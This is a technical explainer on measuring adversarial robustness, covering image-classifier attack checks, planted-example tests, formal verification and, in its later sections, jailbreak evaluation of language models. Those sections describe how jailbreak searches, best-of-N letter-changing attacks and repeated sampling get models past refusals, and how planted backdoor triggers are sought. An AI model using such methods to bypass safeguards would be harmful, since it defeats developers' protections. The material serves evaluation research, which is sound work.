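The guidelines of Carlini and colleagues describe several results that a working attack should always produce. The simplest is that an attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds on every input, because it can turn the image into a picture of something else. If it still fails, the attack is faulty. Similarly, the median ℓ2 distance on MNIST from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a paper that reports a median adversarial distance above 9 contains a mistake.

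Passing this check is weak evidence that an attack works at small budgets. An attack that gradually blends each image into a photograph of another class will eventually change every label, but it may find almost no adversarial examples within 8/255.

The number of successes on a fixed set of inputs also shouldn't fall as the budget grows. Suppose an attack breaks 300 images at 4/255 and 280 at 8/255. All 300 are also vulnerable at the larger budget, so the attack missed at least 20 of them there. A rising count is weaker evidence that the attack works well, because an attack that missed half of the vulnerable inputs at every budget would produce one too.

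Doubling an attack's steps shouldn't raise its success rate. If it does, the original search stopped too early, and the longer one may have as well. Carlini and colleagues say that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1/255, but that some cases have needed a million. If the success rate stays the same, the search has stopped making progress, but it may still have missed adversarial examples. For example, when the gradient is zero, the image doesn't change however many steps the attack takes.

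A gradient-free attack can expose that problem. It uses only the model's outputs, so it should do worse than an attack that also uses gradients. If it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. The evaluator should compare the two attacks input by input, because wherever only the gradient-free attack succeeds, the gradient-based one has missed an adversarial example. Square Attack, which is gradient-free, did better than the gradient-based Auto-PGD on the model of Xiao and colleagues, a sign that the model's gradients were probably misleading.

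*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) found both large and negligible gaps between attacks on MNIST. On an ordinary network with an ℓ2 budget of 1, accuracy was 47.2% under PGD and 47.4% under a randomised attack that doesn't follow gradients. But across three models and five budgets, PGD's worst result was 50.4% above the lowest robust accuracy that any attack reached, while the randomised attack's worst was 5.0% above it.

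Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-free attacks do badly on randomised models. They also fail if they optimise the same unsuitable objective as the gradient attack. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack, yet it greatly overestimated the robustness of the defence with dummy classes.

Purely random sampling is weaker still. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred inputs, which is easy and doesn't depend on gradients. But if the model misclassifies only one billionth of the allowed region, even a million samples have less than a 0.1% chance of finding an error.

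Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy all of it. They also recommend trying new attacks on models deliberately made vulnerable.

### Planting an adversarial example for every input

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed that last suggestion into a test for existing defences. In most classifiers, many layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer turns the features into class scores. The test keeps the feature layers, where most defences operate, and gives the network a new final layer for each test image.

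To build this layer, the evaluator draws two groups of random points around the image. The inner group includes the original image and lies at a distance of less than ξε, where ε is the budget and ξ is between 0 and 1. The boundary group lies at a distance of exactly ε. If ξ = 0.5 and the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, the inner points change every pixel value by less than 4/255.

The evaluator then passes both groups through the feature layers and trains the new final layer to tell them apart. If the layer separates them perfectly, each boundary point is an adversarial example for the original image, because it lies within the budget and the modified network gives it the other label. If perfect separation isn't possible, the evaluator skips the image. The evaluator also rescales the new layer so that its scores fall in the same range as the old layer's, because very large or very small scores can by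 themselves make an attack fail.

Finally, the evaluator runs the original attack on each modified network. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds any adversarial example, planted or not. Every image has at least one, so each failure means the attack missed an existing adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

A high score means little if the test was easy, so the evaluator also tries random points within the budget, about as many as the attack makes queries to the model, and records how often they succeed. The test is harder with more inner points or fewer boundary points. Moving the dividing line between the two groups closer to the boundary points also makes it harder, because fewer points then count as adversarial.

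Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds on almost every image. If the attack never reaches that rate, it fails the test. If it does, the evaluator checks that random sampling succeeds much less often. In their example, PGD had left a defence with 32.32% accuracy, Auto-PGD with 8.16% and FAB with 0.71%. As the test got harder, the scores of PGD and Auto-PGD fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.0.

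#### Why eleven of thirteen evaluations failed

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences with stronger attacks, including Mixup Inference, the defence of Xiao and colleagues, and the detector that tests an image's response to noise. Since the modified networks keep the feature layers, the original attacks presumably had the same difficulties on them as on the real defences.

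Nobody had yet broken the other two. The original attack scored 0.04 on a defence by Sarkar and colleagues because of a programming error. Some layers rescale their signals using averages from the data, and the evaluation code let those averages keep changing during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the averages and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

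The other defence, by Yang and colleagues, uses a detector to reject adversarial images, so the test has two versions. The detector accepts the planted examples in the regular version and rejects them in the inverted version, where the attack has to produce an image that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one version. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 because it targeted only the classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that also imitates the features of a normal image. It scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

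The two evaluations that passed were also wrong. In one, the attack pushed images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it corrected the model's mistake on some misclassified images. The test can't detect this flaw because the modified networks classify every original image correctly. Counting the initially misclassified images as errors would have kept the flaw from affecting the result. The other evaluation passed because its test was too easy. Random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time.

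All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so we can't tell from them how often the test would fail a sound one. The stronger attacks give some indication, since four of the thirteen also scored below 0.95 even though they had broken their defences. An attack can evidently fail the test and still be useful, though these four may well have room for improvement.

### Correcting for the detection rate

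One could try to use the score to estimate how many adversarial examples the attack missed, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from the share of marked fish in a later catch. Suppose a model classifies all 1,000 test images correctly and an attack breaks 400 of them, so measured robust accuracy is 60%. On modified networks with planted examples, the same attack succeeds 80% of the time.

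Let V be the number of vulnerable images, S the number that the attack broke and d its detection rate. If the attack finds vulnerable images at the same rate as planted examples, then S is about dV, so

V ≈ S / d = 400 / 0.8 = 500.

About 100 of the 600 survivors would then be vulnerable, and robust accuracy would be nearer 50% than 60%.

The estimate is also imprecise. If the 80% comes from 100 modified networks, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 71% to 87%, which gives a robust accuracy between 44% and 54%.

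A more serious problem is that the planted rate may not apply to the real model. The evaluator can raise or lower this rate by changing the difficulty of the test, and the recommended procedure makes the test easier until a good attack scores almost 1. The resulting score can be used to pass or fail an attack, but not to estimate its natural detection rate.

Planted examples may also be harder or easier to find than natural ones. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, calculated the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example on small MNIST networks. PGD was very successful when that distance was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distance approached ε. Planted points lie at exactly ε, although the new final layer will usually make some closer points adversarial too. If a model's natural adversarial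 examples are mostly closer, dividing by the attack's success rate on planted examples will overestimate the number of misses.

The new final layer can also remove the cause of the attack's misses. The defence with dummy classes misled attacks through its 20 outputs, and a replacement layer with two ordinary outputs would not mislead them. The attack could then score well on the modified networks while still missing half of the vulnerable inputs on the real one.

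The two rates can be far apart, as they were for Sarkar and colleagues' defence. If its clean accuracy was 90%, the original attack broke about 30% of the images, and dividing by the score of 0.04 would imply that about 750% of them were vulnerable. Nearly all the correctly classified images were in fact vulnerable, so the attack's real detection rate would have been about a third. The score correctly indicated that the evaluation was unreliable, but it could not have been used to correct the result.

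### The canary audit

Jung and Szyller's November 2026 audit also plants something in the model, but for a different purpose. It plants canaries, which are the mislabelled training images near class boundaries described earlier. Small changes restored the true label for 91.10% of the canaries tested, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 36.82%.

Jung and Szyller inserted 500 canaries and tested the 337 for which the model had learned the wrong label. The attack restored the true label for 307 of those.

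They also picked 500 ordinary training images as controls, matching each canary's true class and estimated closeness to a boundary, and left their labels unchanged. The model gave 119 of these the wrong label that the selection method had predicted. The attack restored the true label for 118 of the 119, or 99.16%, and needed smaller changes than for the canaries. High recovery therefore doesn't depend on mislabelling. It seems to be normal for images that are near a boundary but on the wrong side of it, and mislabelling seems mainly to make such images more common.

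The audit shows that a model with an ordinary attack success rate of 37% can have a group of inputs on which small changes nearly always reverse the prediction. It can't show how common such inputs are, because Jung and Szyller selected them for this property. The 91.10% also isn't a detection rate like the score of Zimmermann and colleagues, because there may not be a change within the budget that restores the true label of every canary. Each of the 30 failures may be a missed solution or may have had no solution.

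Comparisons between defences are also difficult. The recovery rate was 91.10% for the method of Mądry and colleagues but only 64.29% for TRADES, another form of adversarial training. The TRADES model had learned the wrong label for 490 of its 500 canaries. As a share of all 500, the attack recovered 61% for the Mądry method and 63% for TRADES. Neither percentage is a clean measure of robustness, but much of the large difference between the two recovery rates comes from which canaries were included in the denominator.

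#### Canaries that the attack did not recover

Jung and Szyller also report a mean recovery radius, the average size of the smallest change that restored the true label. They tried budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The mean covers only successful recoveries, so it leaves out every canary that needed more than 8/255 or that the attack missed. For the model with 307 recoveries, the published mean is 3.87/255. Counting the other 30 canaries as 8/255 raises the mean to about 4.24/255.

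The omission matters more in an experiment that repeated the same canaries several times in the training data. The last column below adds the unrecovered canaries at 8/255:

| Copies of each canary | Recovered | Mean over recovered canaries | Mean up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.88% | 4.48/255 | 5.7/255 |
| 1 | 65.60% | 4.24/255 | 5.5/255 |
| 5 | 47.60% | 5.24/255 | 6.7/255 |
| 10 | 35.88% | 4.54/255 | 6.8/255 |

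Jung and Szyller correctly say that the mean over recovered canaries has no steady trend. They infer from the recovery rate that repetition makes canaries harder to recover, and the radius also supports that conclusion once the failures are included. Between one copy and ten, the published mean rises by 0.3/255, while the mean up to the limit rises by more than 1.2/255.

### Proving that an input is safe

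Even an attack that passes every test can miss something. Formal verification avoids the problem by reasoning about all the allowed changes at once.

The simplest methods calculate a lower and upper limit for each signal in the network. Suppose the correct class's score exceeds the only other class's score by 2a − b, where a and b are two internal signals. If a stays between 0.4 and 0.6 under every allowed change, and b stays between 0.1 and 0.3, the difference is at least 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. Since the difference is always positive, the input has no adversarial example within the budget.

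Such limits can be too pessimistic, because a may never be at its lowest when b is at its highest. If the calculation gives a minimum lead of −0.1, the input may be vulnerable or the calculation may be too crude, so a failed proof is as inconclusive as a failed attack. Tjeng and colleagues compared several methods of this kind with exact answers on small networks that were not trained to be robust. Under ℓ∞, the best method proved safety to less than half the true distance.

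Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether an input is robust, while an incomplete one may not. With a time limit, a complete verifier also leaves some inputs undecided.

Attacks and proofs together give a range for robust accuracy. Take 1,000 inputs, of which the model misclassifies 100 without any attack. An attack breaks another 350, a verifier proves 450 safe, and 100 remain undecided. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a proof, is 45%. Measured robust accuracy counts the undecided inputs as survivors, so it is 55%. With P for the number proved and D for the number undecided,

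P / N ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ (P + D) / N.

The true figure for these 1,000 inputs must lie between 45% and 55%. The lower limit is based on proofs, unlike that of the earlier range for unfinished attack runs.

More work on the undecided inputs can narrow the range from both sides. If a longer attack breaks 30 of them and a longer verification proves another 50 robust, the range becomes 50% to 52%. Counting all 100 as vulnerable would put the model's robustness at 45%, which may be too low simply because the verifier is weak, while counting them all as safe would treat them as proven when they aren't.

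### Exact results on small networks

Tjeng and colleagues turned the question into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The networks they studied consist mostly of linear steps and ReLU units, which output y = max(x, 0). If a unit's input x can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, they describe the unit with a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

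y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

Setting a to 0 forces y to 0, and setting it to 1 forces y to equal x. A solver then searches for an allowed input that gives some wrong class a higher score than the correct one. Any such input is an adversarial example, and if the solver proves that none exists, the original input is safe.

With k such units there are up to 2ᵏ combinations, so the method works only if k is small. A unit whose input is always positive or always negative needs no variable. In one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLU units and an ε of 0.1, an average of 121 units could switch, and the solver needed 3.5 seconds per image. In another network with the same layout but different training, 546 could switch, and the solver needed 136 seconds.

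For five combinations of network and budget, Tjeng and colleagues settled every one of the 10,000 MNIST test images. Their results show exactly what PGD missed under ℓ∞:

| Network | ε | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | PGD's miss rate | Survivors that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 12.4% | 0.8% |
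| Convolutional | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 17.7% | 1.3% |
| Convolutional | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 21.5% | 4.0% |
| Convolutional | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 42.7% | 16.1% |

In the first row, PGD missed about one vulnerable image in nine, but almost all the survivors were safe because few images were vulnerable. In the last row, 976 of the 6,078 survivors had an adversarial example. So the chance that a survivor is safe depends on both the quality of the attack and how many inputs are vulnerable.

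These miss rates don't apply to every PGD attack. At an ε of 0.4, PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 9.76 points here, but by only 2.56 on the MNIST network that Lee and Chandrakasan examined. The networks in the four convolutional rows were also trained to make proofs easier, which may have affected how well PGD worked on them.

PGD has difficulty finding distant adversarial examples. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could therefore train a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie just inside ε, and it would appear robust under PGD while remaining vulnerable.

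For other networks, many images were still undecided after 1,200 seconds each. One such network's robust accuracy was between 69.19% and 85.64%. Another research group's verifier had already proved 372 of the undecided images safe, so combining the two sets of proofs raises the lower limit to 72.91%. Evaluators can combine proofs from different verifiers just as they can combine adversarial examples from different attacks.

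### What verifiers can settle in 2026

Proofs have since reached larger networks, though usually networks trained with proofs in mind. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for six image classifiers of this kind. A leading complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test inputs per model. The last column adds the undecided inputs to certified accuracy:

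| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
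| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's. But the wide network has more than twice as many undecided inputs, and its upper limit on robust accuracy is higher. The verifier could prove more about the standard network, but the data don't establish which network is more robust.

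At 8/255 the ranges are narrow, but the proofs come with lower clean accuracy, about 57% compared with 87.14% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. That model's robust accuracy of 44.04% is higher than any value in these two ranges, but it was measured with attacks, not proved.

The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 inputs undecided. At 1,000 seconds each, these inputs took almost 35 days of running time.

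The competition scores such cases separately. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets 0 for a timeout, a crash or "unknown". Guessing therefore scores better on average than answering "unknown" only if the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the same scoring for the previous year.

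A tool's score is weak evidence of any model's robust accuracy, because the organisers and benchmark designers choose the questions. For one set of small image transformers, the designers removed images that PGD could break with 1,000 restarts and images that a simple verifier could prove safe. The largest classifier in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, but it appeared in only 18 questions, some of which allowed a change to just one pixel.

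#### Statistical certificates

Randomised smoothing, the defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image, provides a different kind of certificate that can be used with larger networks. If at least a share p of the noisy copies would vote for the winning class, the vote can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Jung and Szyller used σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10. A p of 0.9 then gives a certified distance of about 0.32.

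The evaluator has to estimate p from a finite number of copies. Jung and Szyller used 10,000 copies and allowed a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the usual exact lower confidence bound on p is about 0.9993, which limits the certified distance to about 0.8. At a budget of 1, certified accuracy would therefore be zero for any model tested with this number of copies and amount of noise.

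### Checking the proofs

Verifiers can have bugs, so evaluators also test them on problems with known answers. One set of problems in the 2026 competition encodes 100 logic puzzles as small neural networks. Half the puzzles have a solution, and the designer knows which ones. Another set, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that are hard for PGD to find. If a verifier labels a network safe despite a planted counterexample, it has made an error, even if no attack can find that counterexample.

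These tests matter because not every "safe" answer comes from a proof. SobolBox, one of the competing tools, estimates a network's range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, and may report that a property holds if it finds no violation in that range. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. If they counted towards certified accuracy, the total could include inputs for which a violation exists but wasn't found, as can happen when an attack fails.

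Rounding creates a subtler problem, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while a computer running the network rounds at every step. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the limits very slightly, so one tool could correctly prove an input safe while another received credit for breaking it. Since 2026, the altered input has had to satisfy its limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

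## Failed attacks on language models

The targets so far have mostly been classifiers, which return one class from a fixed list, whereas a language model writes text. Developers train most public chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and evaluators test those refusals by attacking the model, which is called red teaming. A jailbreak is an attack that gets the model to comply with a request it should refuse.

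A failed jailbreak is harder to interpret than a failed image attack. The attacker searches over words, and gradients guide that search only roughly. The model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. The reply also can't be checked against a correct class, so a judge, often another language model, has to decide whether the attack succeeded. The judge can miss successful attacks or count failed ones as successes.

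### Searching through tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A text attack can only swap one token for another, whereas an image attack can change a pixel value slightly and compute a new gradient. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it predicts the effect of a swap poorly. Many text attacks also optimise a substitute goal, such as the probability of a particular opening phrase, so they can fail for the same reason as an image attack with the wrong loss.

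*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) reports an early test of two gradient-based attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic text. The goal was to make Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase. Even with 30 adversarial tokens added after the user's question, ARCA succeeded only 8% of the time and GBDA only 1%, so either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak.

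To find out which, the researchers ran both attacks on cases with a known solution, much as Zimmermann and colleagues did for image classifiers. They used GPT-2, a small older model, and chose outputs that only about one in a million token sequences would trigger. Brute force had already found a triggering sequence for each output. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. A million random tries would solve a case this rare about 63% of the time. Because the solutions were rare by design, these figures don't give the miss rate for jailbreaks, but they show that the attacks' failure against Vicuna was very weak evidence of robustness.

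*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) tested whether search methods could recover an exact prompt from the internal numbers that GPT-2 Small computes while processing it. HardPrompts, a gradient-based search, ran for an average of 6,133 seconds and recovered none of 100 prompts. Trying tokens in random order, one position at a time, recovered all of them in 3,890 seconds on average. A third method used gradients to decide which tokens to try first and took 28 seconds. Gradients can therefore be useful in text if the search checks each candidate exactly. But a jailbreak search can't confirm each token before moving to the next, as a search can in this task.

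*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) tested searches on about 800 language models with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour. Three gradient-based searches never recovered the trigger. A simple look-up tried about 24,000 tokens one by one and ranked them by how often they worked. It ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases, but it had a large advantage because Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on its list. In one of the cases, 97% of random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so ranking the trigger first there was uninformative.

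The gradient-based searches found other strings that jailbroke the models, but not the trigger an auditor would be looking for. They still count as successes for an evaluator who wants to know whether any added text can produce a harmful reply. Evaluators who report a success rate for language models therefore need to state what the search was looking for.

### Attempts, prompts and goals

An attempt is one prompt sent to the model and the model's reply. An attacker can send the same prompt many times and can write many prompts for the same harmful goal, such as getting instructions for a particular crime. An evaluation can therefore count failures by attempt, by prompt or by goal.

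Suppose an evaluator has 100 goals, writes ten prompts for each and sends every prompt ten times. Of the 10,000 attempts, 200 succeed. They involve 80 different prompts and 40 different goals:

| Unit | Successes | Total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |
| Prompt, if any attempt with it succeeded | 80 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Goal, if any attempt at it succeeded | 40 | 100 | 40% |

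All three rates are correct. The rate per attempt measures how often an attacker who tries once will succeed, and the rate per goal measures the share of goals an attacker can reach with 100 attempts.

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An evaluator can therefore report the same system, under the same attack, as 1% or 63% vulnerable. A reader who sees only the percentage can't tell whether a high figure comes from a weak system or from many attempts.

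Testing each prompt once also reveals little about how reliably it works. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, sent each of 384 attack prompts 50 times to an application built on GPT-4o. Many prompts almost never worked, while others worked much more often. A single trial has a one-in-ten chance of making a prompt that works 10% of the time look like a success, or one that works 90% of the time look like a failure. Repeating every prompt the same number of times shows which prompts are reliable but doesn't change the average success rate, because the average of the prompts' own rates equals the rate per attempt.

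### What a used-up attempt limit shows

Suppose 100 attempts at a goal all fail and the evaluator stops. This is a completed failure for a limit of 100. If the attempts were independent, the usual 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt is about 3%. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, so the first 100 failures don't show that the next 100 attempts would probably all fail too.

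The bound applies only to this attack, with these model settings and this judge. A different attack may succeed on the first attempt. Some runs also end before reaching the limit. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the paper on unreliable judges mentioned earlier, excluded proprietary models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions. If a suspension cuts off a run, the run is unfinished, and the missing attempts shouldn't count as refusals.

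Extrapolating from the average success rate is risky, because goals differ in difficulty. Each of the following sets of 100 goals has an average success rate of 1% per attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | Goals reached within 100 attempts, on average |
|---|---|
| 1% for every goal | 63 |
| 10% for ten goals, none for the rest | 10 |
| 100% for one goal, none for the rest | 1 |

Estimating a separate success rate for each goal helps, but the estimates can still be too low. If the true rate for a goal is 0.2% per attempt, there is an 82% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. The evaluator would then estimate the rate as zero and predict that any number of attempts would fail, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86%.

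In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this error on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. One attack, which randomly changes letters, succeeded on 92.62% of the requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 attempts. The prediction based on the separate rates from 100 attempts per request was 77.23%.

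Their own method assumes that the goals' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If n attempts have been made on each goal, the share expected to survive a larger number N is roughly

(share surviving n) × (n / N)^α,

where the evaluator estimates α from the spread of successes across goals. If 30% of goals survive 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 12% should survive 1,000. For the attack above, this method predicted 89.44%. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, it reduced the average error from 12.04 percentage points to 1.66.

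In effect, the method treats each surviving goal as a censored value. It can't identify goals that are impossible to achieve, because a beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success and the method therefore always predicts that enough attempts will succeed.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues found that the letter-changing attack did worse on GPT-4.1-mini than another attack, ADV-LLM, when each had one attempt per goal. By 15 attempts it had overtaken ADV-LLM, and at 1,000 it led 92.62% to 75.16%.

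### When two success rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of jailbreaks don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates survival in a wider group of patients. To define that probability, an evaluator must specify what counts as success, which population of goals the test represents, and what the attacker can do.

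They give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition, however many patients took part. Measurement validity requires that the reported rates measure those probabilities, so the goals must be suitable and the judge accurate.

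Their main example comes from a paper by Huang and colleagues that introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. The paper reported a success rate of 0.89 for this attack on a version of Llama 2, compared with 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known gradient-guided attack. But Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies for each goal, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to select the most promising. GCG optimised a prompt for 500 steps and then got one reply. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time.

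Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, using prompts from different stages of its search. Comparing the attacks at equal compute would also be coherent, and might favour Generation Exploitation, because GCG's 500 optimisation steps take a lot of compute. The published rates don't show which attack would do better under either comparison.

They then tested how much repetition alone can achieve. For 100 harmful requests, the success rate per reply stayed near 0.2 under most settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 replies rose as they made the model's word choice more random. Some requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success per reply to a small chance, which adds up over 49 replies.

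In another experiment, the researchers sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 replies to each. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference is unreliable. Still, a new jailbreak that reports its best result over many attempts should beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

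The choice of requests can also make a success rate invalid. The earlier study's 160 requests included ten about political activities that were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged one to be a clear violation, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Such a test wrongly counts a helpful answer to an acceptable request as a successful attack.

### How often judges are wrong

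*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a large human check of automated judges. The researchers used 100 HarmBench requests to run five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The StrongREJECT judge scored the replies, and people labelled 6,642 that it had classified as harmful. They rated each reply from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

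The labellers judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 replies, or 22%, to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but the counts are clear.) The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset in which half the replies were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time on replies from Llama-3.1-8B to unmodified requests, and 58% of the time on replies from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict didn't fix the problem. Combining several judges didn't either, because they often agreed on the same wrong answer.

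These accuracies apply to difficult cases, because StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless reply in the test as harmful. Most replies in a real evaluation are plain refusals that any judge should recognise, so the judges' accuracy over all replies would be much higher. But the difficult cases determine the success rate, since an attack counts as a success whenever the judge marks even one of its replies as harmful.

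Repeated sampling multiplies false positives, just as it multiplies chance errors in randomised classifiers. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, an attack with 100 attempts per goal will appear to succeed on about 63% of goals, even if the model never gives a harmful reply.

This probably explains the reversed ranking mentioned earlier. Best-of-N samples many replies and keeps the one the judge rates most harmful. Its success rate fell from the highest to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's reported rate by the judge's precision for that attack (the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful). With made-up numbers, an attack with a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 20% falls to 18%, while one with a reported rate of 50% and a precision of 60% falls only to 30%.

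The correction applies to an attack that stops at its first flagged reply. If Best-of-N instead collected ten flagged replies for a goal, and each independently had a 20% chance of being harmful, at least one would be harmful 89% of the time. Stopping at a false positive leaves the remaining attempts unused, so Best-of-N might recover some of its lead if it continued until a person confirmed a success. The reversal still shows that the original ranking was unreliable. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per goal.

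### Why the result is no longer a bound

In image attacks, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy because evaluators can check every reported success. With language models, missed attacks still make a model look more robust than it is, but a judge can also make it look less robust by counting failed attacks as successes, so the measured value is no longer an upper bound.

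Suppose a model is vulnerable on 40 of 100 goals. An attack with one reply per goal gets a harmful reply on 30 of them, and the judge classifies all 100 replies:

| | Flagged as harmful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Harmless | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The search missed ten vulnerable goals, the judge overlooked six harmful replies, and it invented 14 successes. The reported rate is

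40 − 10 − 6 + 14 = 38%.

The reported 38% is close to the true 40% only because the judge's errors nearly cancel. If the judge had flagged 28 of the harmless replies instead of 14, the reported rate would have been 52%, and the model would have looked more vulnerable than it is. A reader who sees only the reported rate can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

Having people check only the flagged replies restores the lower bound. They would confirm 24 of the 38, so at least 24% of the goals are vulnerable if the people are right. This takes much less work than checking every reply, but it doesn't measure what the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has the same limitation, because its labellers never saw the replies that StrongREJECT had classified as safe.

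### Correcting for the judge's errors

To estimate how many replies were truly harmful, the evaluator also needs the judge's recall, which is the share of truly harmful replies that it flags. The formula is

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision / recall.

Multiplying the measured rate by precision removes the false positives, and dividing by recall adds back the harmful replies that the judge overlooked. In the example, precision is 24/38, or 63%, and recall is 24/30, or 80%. The corrected rate is 38% × (24/38) / 0.8 = 30%, which matches the 30 harmful replies. This is still below the true 40%, because correcting for the judge's errors doesn't account for the ten goals that the search missed.

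Precision depends on how common harmful replies are, so precision measured on one attack doesn't carry over to another. If a weaker attack gets harmful replies on only 5% of goals, the same judge will flag 80% of those replies and 20% of the harmless ones, for a reported rate of 23%. Correcting that rate with the old precision and recall gives 18%, more than three times the true 5%.

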